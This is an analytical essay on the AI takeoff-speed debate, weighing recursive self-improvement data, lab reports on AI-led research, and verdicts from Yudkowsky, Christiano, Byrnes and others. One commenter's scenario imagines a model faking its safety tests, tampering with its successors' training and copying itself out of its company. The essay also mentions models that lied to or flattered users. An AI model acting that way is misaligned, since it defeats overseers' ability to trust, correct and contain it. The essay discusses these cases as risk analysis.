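A takeoff requires more than a one-time speed-up. Better AI must produce better algorithms, which produce still better AI, and this feedback must be strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows why this may not follow. Each improvement can make the next one harder to find, as has happened in industries from farming to semiconductors. Progress could then slow even at a company that had automated all of its research.

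The paper measures the strength of the loop by multiplying three quantities: how much additional research effort improves algorithms, how much better AI adds to research effort, and how much better algorithms improve AI. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. With the available data, this requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. The paper roughly estimates that each point has raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, so the loop has about 60 percent of the necessary strength. The loop also shows signs of getting stronger.

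This gives Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile a more exact meaning, with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas in the role of the lost neutrons. The comparison also helps gradualists. In a loop of strength k, each gain produces a further gain k times as large, which produces another, and the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

At a strength of 0.6, the feedback eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback. At 0.8 progress becomes 5 times as fast, and at 0.9 it becomes 10 times as fast. If the loop strengthened slowly, progress would therefore speed up greatly and visibly before the loop reached the threshold of 1. If its strength instead rose from 0.6 to above 1 within one or two generations of models, these effects would have little time to build up, and there would be much less warning.

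Crossing the threshold need not be dramatic either. Suppose that every 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes the next improvements come 1.1 percent faster. By the time algorithms were ten times better, their growth rate would have risen by only about 26 percent. At 2 percent instead of 1.1 percent, it would have risen tenfold.

The paper also predicts temporary "growth spurts", because AI will speed up some parts of training much more than others. For example, if two necessary processes each use 50 units of compute and AI makes one of them 50 times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 51, and perfecting that process would save only one more. Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. A sudden acceleration lasting a few months would therefore not prove that the loop had become self-sustaining.

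### What the companies report

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is one level below full autonomy and means that AI does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. No work was rated fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than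 90 percent of the work.

The increase from under 1 percent to 26 percent may look sudden partly because of the rating scale. If AI already did nearly enough of a task to count as leading it, a small improvement would move the task into the higher category. Strict scoring made emergent abilities look sudden in the same way. The ratings also come from the company's own models.

Even a correct figure would be weak evidence about speed. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and did not help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real speed-up could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. In April, Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview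 did not compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model.

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before. Globaia reports METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up, which would mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. Under Tadepalli's formula, that effect would require labor to be about three times as productive. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

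Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, to avoid helping competitors, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

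In one of two differing accounts, Google DeepMind reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

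The following month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). He meant that AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but a company can release models more often without its best model improving faster.

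The October account is better evidence about speed because it refers to a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution. Both accounts could still be true, because AI can be important to how a company works without measurably changing its rate of progress. The reports from Google DeepMind and Anthropic suggest a speed-up between nothing noticeable and a factor of two. The forum writer lc's claim that heavy use of AI in research has brought no sharp gain is still defensible on these figures.

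### Whether AI can choose the experiments

Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, and this remains a human bottleneck unless AI can do it well. If it can, a company needs fewer experiments to make the same progress, which also eases the limit on compute. Anthropic has tested this by asking Claude to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

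*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models more carefully, on eight open-ended research tasks such as choosing data to train a language model. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model and human expert. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same limit as the models of 40 hours on one processor. A model scored 2 if it matched the best expert's result in half the processor time.

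The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate that a company would progress about 1.5 times as fast if AI made all its experiments 2.3 times as efficient.

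However, the quality of the models' final results showed no such acceleration and doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. If an expert's last 20 hours of experiments bring only a small improvement, a model that matches the expert in half the time scores 2 even if its final result is hardly better. The acceleration is real if what matters is saving compute.

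Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models had come up with new ideas. They sorted 540 of the models' solutions by originality and found that every component already existed in the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs. People who expect AI research to stall without original ideas can cite this result, but the human experts did not invent anything on these tasks either. The test may be too short or too narrow to distinguish original researchers from competent ones.

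The tasks were also easier to measure than much real research. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts had known the scoring method, so they might have done worse without it too. *TasteVal* also does not test the choice of which problems to work on.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing models of takeoff. In the AI Futures Model, the probability that better research judgment alone would cause an ever faster acceleration rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts. In the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress became self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directed all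 the experiments and no research money went to people. If people still received a third of the spending, progress became self-sustaining only in the upper half of the range, and never when experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. The amount of work left to people therefore affects the result about as much as the AI's skill does.

### Readings that would separate the two views

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long AI would be only mediocre at improving itself, and Yudkowsky thought it might be a month or an hour. If the help that AI gave researchers in 2026 counts as mediocre self-improvement, that stage has already lasted longer, which is evidence against the shortest versions of his forecast. It is only weak evidence against a version in which people remain essential for another year or two and progress then accelerates enormously within months. Neither man gave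 probabilities for a doubling of research speed, so the 2026 figures cannot be used to calculate a likelihood ratio.

The most useful measurement would be the speed of algorithmic progress as people do less of the work. Gradualists should expect progress to become 3, then 5, then 10 times as fast over several years. Defenders of the discontinuity view should expect its speed to stay fairly low while people are still needed, then rise many times over in a few months. If a company let AI direct nearly all its research for a year and progress was still only three or four times as fast as before, that would be strong evidence against the discontinuity view. It would mean that compute or the difficulty of finding new ideas had held AI back even when people were no longer slowing the work.

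Two other measurements could give earlier notice. One is the productivity gain from each point of AI ability, now about 9 percent. A slow rise toward 15 percent would fit the gradualists' view, while a jump well past 15 percent in one generation of models would fit Yudkowsky's. The other is the quality of final results on tests like *TasteVal*. If that quality began to double every few months, or if AI started to contribute original ideas, the acceleration would no longer come only from using less compute.

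How far the effect spread would also matter. Several companies accelerating at about the same time would fit Hanson's picture of shared progress, while one company pulling years ahead would fit Yudkowsky's. World output is a less useful measure here, because AI could become very good at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work. Research could then accelerate sharply while the economy grew at its usual rate, and Christiano's output-doubling test would not detect the change.

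Companies already have much of the necessary data. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Its survey of the evidence found no public data on how much compute AI uses while doing research. As long as companies keep such figures secret, research inside one of them could speed up sharply some time before outsiders could measure it.

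## Verdicts on the debate as a whole

Most people who have published an overall judgment put Christiano ahead of Yudkowsky, usually by a modest margin. They point to AI's revenue, heavy investment in it and the absence of a sudden jump. Yudkowsky has conceded that AI is taking longer to pass through the human range than he expected. People who still expect a sudden takeoff mostly accept these facts but say they don't test that view. Some say AI cannot yet do research alone, and others say language models are the wrong kind of system.

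### A score for the 2021 conversations

In the August 2025 forum discussion about whether takeoff had begun, one commenter reread part of the 2021 conversations and thought Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted larger effects, revenue and investment before AGI, which the industry seemed on track for, and smoother improvement in coding ability. The commenter thought Christiano was wrong to expect Nvidia to lose its high markup, but mentioned this only as an aside. Yudkowsky won the olympiad bet.

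The commenter called this a quick take and added the olympiad bet only afterward, having not yet reached it when rereading the debate. Yudkowsky was hard to score because he had mostly avoided confident predictions, so Christiano's lead partly reflects his willingness to make forecasts. Revenue and investment are closely related, so they are not two independent successes. Still, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has more than quadrupled since the end of 2025, and the verdict would be easier to defend today.

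### Weeks or years

The same discussion had started from a chart that Yudkowsky used in 2008. It puts a "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence, far above a chimpanzee and with a vast space above them. In 2025 an X user wrote that the biggest lesson of the past few years was that this chart was completely wrong.

Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". In his defense, he said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the subject. He added that crossing the distance had so far taken less than 7 percent of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

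Forum readers then disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One had always taken the chart to be about how far intelligence can exceed Einstein's, which no recent evidence affects. Another, who had called the chart Yudkowsky's most obvious error, accepted this and apologized for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then joined the thread and told this critic there was nothing to take back, because he had meant to concede that he was wrong about how long AI would take to cross the range of human intelligence.

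His own dates give a rough measure of the error. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis two and a half years later. If that proof counts as Einstein's level, AI took about that long to cross the human range in mathematics, and it has not finished crossing it in most other work.

Whether two and a half years is fast depends on the comparison. One commenter said that even if it took another ten years, with two theoretical breakthroughs and a slump in AI research along the way, that would be "damn close to a vertical curve". The commenter who had worked at MIRI, and remembered a forecast of days, weeks or months, agreed that ten years is short on a cosmic scale, but argued that many of MIRI's other predictions from that time make sense only if the crossing takes weeks. That is a good reason to use the stricter standard, because in two years a government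 can pass laws and a company can test several generations of models, but they could hardly do so in two weeks.

In a 2026 discussion, another participant complained that people now describe the self-improving AI of the old debate as something they merely hadn't ruled out. Someone replied that Yudkowsky took no position on takeoff speed in a 2008 paper and argued only that people must be ready for the fastest plausible case. Both accounts have a basis in what he wrote. In his debate with Hanson, though, he went beyond urging readiness and called a rise within weeks or hours "likely". He also placed it "at some point" in AI's development. The slow crossing by language models therefore counts against the chart but doesn't rule out a later rise within weeks.

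According to one defense of Yudkowsky, his error was minor because it was about language models, not intelligence. The argument is that models quickly reached a roughly human level by imitating text by ordinary people, which developers could easily collect from the internet. Progress then became very slow because no comparable collection exists of the reasoning of geniuses. On this account, an AI that learned in some other way could still go from dull to brilliant very quickly. A critic replied that progress had not slowed, since METR's time horizon had grown at least as fast after developers stopped relying on ever more text as it had before. Results from 2026 support the critic, at least in mathematics.

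Another commenter thought parts of the 2008 picture had aged well, because the best models and the third-best differ only by small adjustments to the same basic design, much as Einstein's brain differs only slightly from anyone else's. The commenter also took the chart to imply that the computers of 2025 were already enough to train a superintelligence if somebody found the right methods. Nobody has tested that directly. Kaplan's report that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations slightly supports it, because it shows how much progress better methods can bring without larger training runs.

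### Sacks's claim that the predictions failed

The most prominent verdict came from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who wrote on X on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the statement, and the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it with his endorsement in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Cowen was pleased with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released two days before Sacks's post, but thought it counted against extreme predictions of both destruction and utopia.

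Sacks thought events had contradicted the prediction that the leading model would improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He said the leading models had similar benchmark scores and their makers kept overtaking one another, which he thought should be impossible in a rapid takeoff. Models were also specializing in areas such as coding and mathematics. Five large American companies were competing, and open models offered 80 to 90 percent of the ability for 10 to 20 percent of the cost. He added that the race was highly dynamic and "this could change".

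Most of this evidence bears on whether takeoff will be local. Hanson expected progress to spread among many projects, and in 2025 it did. Christiano had made a similar judgment earlier. He recalled that the 2008 debate was about whether a small group could quickly take over the world, and he thought nine people were even less likely to do so once AI projects cost billions of dollars. By then, people were mostly asking whether a $10 trillion company could suddenly grow to $300 trillion, which he considered a completely different question.

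This is much weaker evidence about speed. Rival companies would also overtake one another before a sudden takeoff, right up to the moment it began. If close competition in 2025 was highly probable on both views, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A critic of the White House's position compared it to calling a November 2019 warning about Covid a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody you knew had caught it. The comparison assumes that takeoff is coming, which is the point in dispute, but the critic is right about this gap in Sacks's argument.

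Some of Sacks's supporting points have also weakened. He wrote that people had to prompt models heavily, verify their output and repeat the process to get anything of value. A year later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's AI research. Competition was still close in late 2026, but if Anthropic kept up its faster pace and Google DeepMind did not speed up, a gap would begin to open between the companies, which Sacks thought events had ruled out.

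### lc's review of Yudkowsky's 2022 list

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons to expect that building AGI would by default kill everyone. Christiano soon replied, agreeing with about half of it. In April 2026 the forum writer lc went through the list point by point and concluded that four years of progress had supported Christiano's predictions more than Yudkowsky's. lc, who is not an alignment researcher, still agreed with most of the list and had not expected the review to change their mind so much.

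Much of the list is about alignment, but it bears on takeoff because Yudkowsky expected many of the problems to appear together after a sharp gain in capability. lc wrote that "such fast capability gains have not arrived yet", even though companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. Developers had needed to adapt their safety methods only from one model to the next, and each step had been small.

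lc was most impressed by a passage in Christiano's reply. Writing when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, he had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and had expected such systems to be useful in research before they could carry out long projects alone. lc thought this described the models of 2026 well and even anticipated the idea of a time horizon. lc also credited him with expecting that the first large advances in science would come from people working closely with AI. The mathematics of 2026 fits that only in part. Alpöge guided Claude toward the Riemann proof, but OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems with far less human help.

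Yudkowsky often answers such comparisons by saying that one can know where a rocket will land without predicting its path. lc replied that some people who had predicted the path well also disagreed with him about the landing, and that an outsider should suspect they understood rockets better. lc also complained that Yudkowsky's arguments depend on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful", without specifying when a danger should appear. This is a fair objection to using the list as a forecast, but the dangers could be real even if the arguments are vague about timing.

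### Replies to the review

lc had originally written that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted the rocket's path quite precisely. One commenter objected that this described "basically just Paul". The commenter agreed that Christiano was ahead but thought the gap was not huge, citing the lost olympiad bet and his reported 40 percent for a slow takeoff. Another participant answered that several people had publicly agreed with Christiano's predictions at the time, even if they would not have thought of all his arguments themselves. The first commenter withdrew the phrase but maintained that nobody, Christiano included, had predicted the path precisely. lc then softened the sentence.

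The number of people who agreed with Christiano matters less than it may seem. If they agreed after reading his arguments, their success is further evidence that the arguments were good, but their forecasts were not independent.

A different reply accepts that capability has risen smoothly and denies that this is reassuring. Let x be an AI's capability relative to the level at which it becomes dangerous, and suppose the danger is

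danger = max(0, x)

If x starts at −50 and rises by 1 a month, the danger stays at zero for 50 months and then begins to climb, although x rises at the same rate throughout. The commenter imagined a series of models that all seem fairly harmless until one of them fakes its safety tests, tampers with the training of its successors and copies itself out of the company, even though it is a quite ordinary improvement over the model before it.

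This resembles the effect of strict scoring on emergent abilities. It also takes Christiano's description of how capability grows as given, but casts doubt on the practical benefit of a gradual takeoff, which is supposed to give people time to learn from weaker systems. The formula overstates the problem by making the danger exactly zero below the threshold. Participants in the same discussion mentioned existing models that lied to users or flattered them, both mild forms of the behavior people worry about. Whether developers would learn enough from such mild cases to prevent the serious one is a question about alignment that can't be answered from the shape of the capability curve.

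Commenters also argued about how far training in one skill improves others. Yudkowsky had claimed in his list that whatever makes an AI good at the tasks people want will readily make it good at tasks they do not want. lc thought this had turned out wrong, because companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular skills and models improved fastest at those. An opponent replied that nobody can push one skill far ahead without improving the whole model, and that models trained as software engineers also become good lawyers. A third participant leaned toward lc, having thought that reinforcement learning might generalize broadly but seen little sign of it when OpenAI's first reasoning models came out.

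The answer affects takeoff because a sudden gain would be decisive only if it extended to many abilities at once. In November 2026, METR and Epoch AI found a gap between checkable tasks and work that requires judgment, which favors lc. Yudkowsky would care about one exception, AI research, where many tasks are checkable.

### Small economic effects as a point for Yudkowsky

Two forum commenters disagreed in 2026 about whether AI's economic effects supported Yudkowsky or Christiano. One found the effects surprisingly small given how capable and easy to use the models were, and called this a win for Yudkowsky's view. The other replied that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4 percent of US output and growing very fast, and that Yudkowsky's view had predicted much less. This second commenter thought Christiano had expected more than $10 trillion of revenue before any AI could easily take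 over the world. The commenter now considered that unlikely but thought more than $1 trillion was likely, which would be closer to Christiano's figure than to Yudkowsky's on a logarithmic scale.

The comparison is hard to check because Yudkowsky never gave a figure. If his view implied $10 billion, the halfway point between that and Christiano's $10 trillion on a logarithmic scale is about $316 billion, so current revenue of $131 billion is closer to Yudkowsky's view. If his view implied $1 billion, the halfway point is $100 billion, so current revenue is closer to Christiano's. If revenue reached $1 trillion, Christiano would be closer in both cases.

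The first commenter answered that someone in 2021 who learned that Yudkowsky would win the olympiad bet, and that the winning models would be general ones that anybody could soon use, would have expected to know by now whether world output would double in four years before it doubled in one. The question was still open. This is a better argument than the growth figures alone, because it compares the economy with what AI can do. Christiano himself had said in 2021 that very capable AI with little economic value would be evidence for Yudkowsky. Revenue of $131 billion is substantial, but it is small for systems that can solve problems mathematicians had worked on for decades.

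### Byrnes's defense of sudden takeoff

Steven Byrnes, who objected to Christiano's revenue calculation in 2023, gave the fullest recent defense of the discontinuity view in a two-part essay in 2025. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Many of them regard the old picture, in which a small team's AI becomes superintelligent within weeks or months, as extremely unlikely or already refuted. Byrnes still holds something close to that picture because he doesn't expect language models to lead to superintelligence.

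Byrnes expects it to come from a different kind of AI that learns as the human brain does. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing almost nothing. The human genome is small, so the brain's design can't be very complicated. Yet the same design enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers have not yet found, and that enormous amounts of compute and engineering make up for its absence in language models.

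He thinks that once somebody finds it, training a human-level system might take only a single gaming graphics card. He expects that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years implied by *AI 2027*, which itself describes a fast takeoff. In calendar time, the whole change might take zero to two years. Unlike Yudkowsky, he doesn't think self-improvement is essential, because an AI good enough at research to improve itself would already be superhuman at nearly everything else.

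One objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method. Byrnes answers that people sometimes overlook simple and valuable ideas for a long time, as they did with wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved despite a $1 million prize, and wondered whether billions of dollars would have been enough to solve it. A language model has since helped to prove the hypothesis, after companies had spent billions on AI. This slightly favors Christiano's belief that heavy investment leaves few large discoveries to be made.

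A commenter replied that Christiano's arguments apply to any kind of AI. Someone will have a worse version of a new method before anyone has the complete one. Developers could combine that version with language models, or run it on a huge cluster long before it is efficient enough for a gaming GPU. The commenter expected a system that automates large parts of AI research to appear this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Another participant added that evolution improves things in small steps, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they were added. Someone objected that this may not hold for people who copy the result. Engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in place.

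Byrnes compared his future AI to the game-playing program AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player and very little more to surpass everyone. The commenter looked at the closely related AlphaGo Zero. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, one version went from roughly the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best, so its total training compute grew less than threefold. Allowing for other evidence, the commenter estimated that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

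If compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold a year, a developer's effective compute grows 24-fold a year, and it would cross that range in about 13 to 22 months. For AI in general, the commenter expected slower returns near the top of the human range, which would lengthen the crossing to more than three years. But these figures depend on the developer already using about as much compute as it can get. If the first human-level system runs on one gaming card, as Byrnes expects, a 300-fold increase would take 300 cards, which a company could rent in an afternoon.

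The commenter forecast a takeoff of about six months to a few years, which overlaps with Byrnes's range of zero to two years. They disagree more about what comes before takeoff. Byrnes expects the economy to look much as it does now and the new method to seem obscure, while the commenter expects people to have already seen weaker versions do valuable work at great expense.

Language models have done better since 2025 than the essay suggests. Byrnes thought they would remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools, and that learning by imitation could not go beyond existing human knowledge. Models have since solved problems that no human had, and at Anthropic they lead some of the research. He said he could be wrong about their limits and expected to find out soon. His example of something they would never do was founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue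 without human help. Models probably can't do that yet, since they fell short of Epoch AI's standard for ordinary office work in November 2026.

### Why graded scenarios mostly score dates

*AI 2027* describes month by month how AI might develop from 2025 through 2027. In February 2026 its authors published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the scenario's first year with what happened. Such a grade mainly measures whether progress is ahead of schedule or behind it, so it provides little evidence about takeoff.

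Suppose a scenario has 12 months of steady progress, followed much later by a three-month takeoff, but only eight months' worth of that progress occurs in the first year. The scenario gets a grade of two-thirds, and its author may postpone the takeoff. The grade is not evidence about whether the takeoff will last three months or ten years, because a scenario with either length would begin with the same steady progress.

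The score for AI's effect on the speed of research illustrates the problem. Research speed is the quantity most relevant to takeoff, but nobody can observe it directly, and the scenario's authors called their value an educated guess. The score, 17 percent, compared the pace of change with the forecast pace. One of the authors explained in a comment at the blog Second Thoughts that it was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how large the effect was at the start.

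Public arguments about forecasts have the same emphasis. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* quotes Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, as writing that "timelines keep expanding". It also notes that a "short" timeline once meant decades, while some people now call a decade "long". Yudkowsky's post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) criticizes Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for expecting AGI too late and putting the risk of ruin too low. Both criticisms could be right whatever the shape of takeoff.

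Predicted dates for AGI can also shift back and forth while AI itself improves steadily. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how short timelines became popular after the first reasoning models, lost support during 2025 and returned in early 2026, when many experts began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Its own judgment was that AI had been getting "gradually but relentlessly" more useful every month for years. This favors the gradualists on the shape of progress for the period it covers.

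### The verdicts compared

The table also includes 1a3orn's earlier review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

| Scorer | Date | Main evidence | Verdict | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a3orn | 2023 | Side predictions from 2008 | Hanson did a little better than Yudkowsky | Anything from a tie to a large lead is defensible |
| Byrnes | 2025 | The human brain and the limits of language models | Sudden takeoff is still likely | Strong belief, but he could be wrong about language models |
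| Sacks | August 2025 | Close competition among similar models | Predictions of rapid takeoff were wrong | Firm about the past, but the situation could change |
| Reader of the 2021 conversations | August 2025 | Revenue, investment, coding and the olympiad bet | Christiano "mildly better" | Low, after a partial rereading |
| Yudkowsky | August 2025 | Time AI has taken to cross the human range | He underestimated the distance, but won his bet | Clear about the error |
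| lc | April 2026 | The 2022 list and Christiano's reply | Christiano predicted better, and no sharp gain has come | Fairly high, though open to revision |
| Critic of lc's review | 2026 | Olympiad bet and Christiano's reported 40 percent | Christiano is ahead, but not by much | Moderate |
| Commenter on the economy | 2026 | Small economic effects for such capable AI | A point for Yudkowsky | Tentative |

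## Why informed observers disagree

The verdicts conflict mostly because scorers make different choices before they look at any evidence. They decide which version of a view to score, whether the period that tests it has begun, and what to conclude when someone made no forecast. They also decide which systems count as early AGI, which measure to use, and whether something that arrived early also arrived suddenly. Two people who accept the same facts can therefore reach opposite verdicts. Loyalty and hindsight also contribute, but less.

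### Which version, and when the test begins

Christiano took over the gradualist view from Hanson but expected a faster takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting takeoff to last decades or centuries, while Christiano wrote in his 2018 essay that he expected its final stages to take years. An AI revolution that took ten years from start to finish would be too fast for Hanson's version but could easily fit Christiano's.

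Hanson also predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc's database well before it could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Language models are evidence against both claims. Anyone who judges gradualism by Hanson's statements will therefore find errors that Christiano didn't make.

Observers can pick different winners depending on which version of the claims they score. Sacks scored the 2008 claim that one project would leave the others behind, which close competition among AI companies counts against. Christiano's 2021 forecasts about revenue and investment also seem to support the gradualists, but his 2018 output test currently seems to count against them.

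Scorers also disagree about whether the predictions can be tested yet. lc argued that companies were already using AI heavily in research, so the absence of a sharp gain by April 2026 counted against Yudkowsky. The commenter who offered a 2:1 bet against Christiano set aside similar evidence, arguing that sudden progress should start only once AI can do the research itself. One reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the 2008 questions, since Hanson believed the decisive period was still far away and Yudkowsky expected AI to change a lot before then. Postponing judgment is consistent, but scorers who do so should say what would make the predictions testable, because otherwise no amount of smooth progress could count as evidence.

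### Forecasts that nobody made

Christiano's revenue calculation treats Yudkowsky's lack of a forecast as an even spread of probability over six orders of magnitude, while Byrnes thinks it should count as no prediction. Another commenter supported Byrnes with the more general argument that a theory about AI beyond the human level may predict little about the AI that comes before it, so early observations barely test the theory.

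A defender of Yudkowsky has suggested a possible way around the problem, in which Christiano would list many concrete predictions and Yudkowsky would bet against the list as a whole. Yudkowsky would not need to know which trends would break, because anyone who expects a bumpy future should expect more of these predictions to fail than someone who expects smooth progress would. A critic replied that this let Yudkowsky judge Christiano's list by a standard known only to Yudkowsky, and that nobody should get credit for trying to find a bet.

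The critic is right about the record, but the proposal would work if Yudkowsky stated how many failures he expected. Suppose Christiano makes 20 independent predictions and gives each a 90 percent chance of coming true, so he expects two to fail. Yudkowsky gives each a 75 percent chance, so he expects five to fail. If five do fail, the likelihood ratio favors Yudkowsky by about 6 to 1. If only two fail, it favors Christiano by about 4 to 1. This test doesn't require either man to forecast when the world will end or guess what the other would have said.

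### What counts as early AGI

Byrnes's defense of sudden takeoff depends on the claim that language models are fundamentally different from the AI that will take off. If he is right, their smooth progress is almost no evidence about how takeoff will go.

In *paulfchristiano's Shortform* (2023), Christiano estimated how much the early evidence should raise his belief that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world, which had been 25 percent. He thought people were almost certain to see deep learning automating real mental work while revenue and investment grew very fast if the transformation was coming, and gave those observations about a 25 percent chance if it wasn't. That likelihood ratio of about 4 would raise his belief to 57 percent, and he reported moving to 50.

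Byrnes replied that pocket calculators also automate human mental work, and that he had seen little evidence either way on whether language models would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano answered that he would grow more skeptical of any fundamental divide if the systems became more useful every year. He added that someone shameless enough could deny indefinitely that the systems show "real strong cognition."

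Byrnes's category is legitimate, since technologies do reach limits and get replaced by others. But it also means that almost none of the evidence scorers have used can count against his view, so the category needs support from tasks that language models continue to fail. He has named some, such as building a large company without human help. Each one that a model completes should make the category less convincing.

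### Which measure to use

One commenter gave Yudkowsky a point in 2026 because AI had affected the economy so little, even though AI revenue had grown enormously. A reader of the 2021 conversations had earlier counted that revenue in Christiano's favor. The verdict depends on the measure, much as the apparent shape of progress on a benchmark depends on whether answers are scored by exact match.

Some people reject economic output as a measure altogether. They care most about the point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent an AI catastrophe. That point might come years before or after growth speeds up. If it comes before, Christiano's output test will come too late to be useful, even if it correctly describes the takeoff.

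People can also agree on how fast AI improves in calendar time but disagree about whether that is fast. One commenter distinguished this speed from how fast AI improves relative to people. People can learn from AI, use it as a tool and pass on what it teaches them. If they keep up this way, even a quick takeoff might seem manageable to those living through it. The commenter thought this was closest to what Hanson meant in 2008, and doubted that people would keep up with an AGI for long.

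How sudden progress seems also depends on how much of it the observer sees. Engineers inside a company might build a powerful system through many small improvements, while the public sees nothing until the company announces it. Everyone else would then remember a jump where the engineers remember gradual progress.

### Early or sudden: the dispute over "slow takeoff"

The critic of lc's review thought Christiano's lead was modest, partly because Christiano had lost the olympiad bet. But that bet was about a date, and an ability can arrive years early without any jump if progress is steadily faster than people expected.

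Someone surprised by how capable an AI has become might mistake that surprise for evidence of a discontinuity. Suppose one AI's ability rises by 10 points a year, from zero in 2020 to 100 in 2030, while another's stays at 10 points until 2029 and then climbs to 100 within a year. Only the second has a sudden takeoff, but someone who had expected 10 points in 2025 would be badly surprised by the first, which would already be at 50.

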